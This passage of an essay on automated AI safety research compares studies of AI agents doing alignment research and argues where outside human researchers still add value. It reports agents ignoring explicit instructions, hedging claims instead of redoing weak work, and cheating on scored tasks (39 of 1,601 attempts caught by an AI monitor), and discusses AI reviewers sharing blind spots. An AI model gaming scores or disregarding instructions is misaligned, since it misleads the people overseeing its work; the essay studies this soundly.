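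The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches, but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the page limit. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent used up its budget in about two days.

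Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so others could check the verdicts, and they plan to test stronger models.

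The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they tested agents under different conditions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents got a score every half hour or so that showed whether an idea had worked. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, and they did this badly. One study also compared the agents with people who worked for up to eight hours without feedback, while the other compared them with months of human research.

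### What still calls for outside people

Agents have made it easy to search the literature, write code, run many versions of an experiment and improve a known score. The case for involving outsiders now depends more on their ability to check results, bring knowledge from other fields and find new problems.

Outsiders are probably hardest to replace in checking research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers also leaves the mistakes that those reviewers are least likely to notice. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious errors, together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they have exactly the same blind spots. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the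 methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a count that excludes any cheating it missed.

One argument against relying on people is that they share blind spots too, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves expect human judgement to fail on some of these tasks. An organiser could get a second opinion from another company's model at very little cost. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers didn't prove they had good judgement by consistently rejecting two papers, because both papers were bad. An AI reviewer also can't make a lab's claims about itself more credible if the lab chooses the model and the questions.

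The evidence that knowledge from other fields helps is weaker. Models have read far more economics and biology than any safety team, and human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. Left alone, agents do tend to follow the most popular method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. This seems to leave room for somebody with a different background, but when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas in a separate test on jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. When they instead required the agents to propose something surprising, AI judges rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas.

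But all 28 people were AI safety researchers, and much of what they knew was probably in the papers that the agents had read. The study provides little evidence about what an economist or a nurse could add, especially from experience that nobody has written down. An organiser could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment with ideas from people outside the field.

Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, which is the best argument for asking outsiders for new problems. Chen and colleagues list failures that have no benchmark as a weakness of their approach. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and two AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers high for correctness but low for novelty and generality. The reviewers also thought the main answer was usually partly predictable from the study's design. AI judgements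 of so few papers are only weak evidence that agents choose dull questions.

A lab can also look for new failures in its records of how people use its models, which outsiders rarely see. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict failures in the next generation of systems, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. If these work, outsiders will have less to add, but they would still be useful for finding failures that a lab's records don't show, such as harm that appears only after a user has acted on bad advice.

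Outsiders can also define what counts as solving a problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark of 15 open scientific problems for which scientists set the conditions for success. Agents attempt the problems, and an automated judge checks each submission against those conditions and a separate list of reasons not to trust it. A safety organisation could pay outside experts to write problems in this form and let agents make the first attempts. It could then measure the experts' contribution by counting the problems that were new to its staff and led to a result that somebody used.
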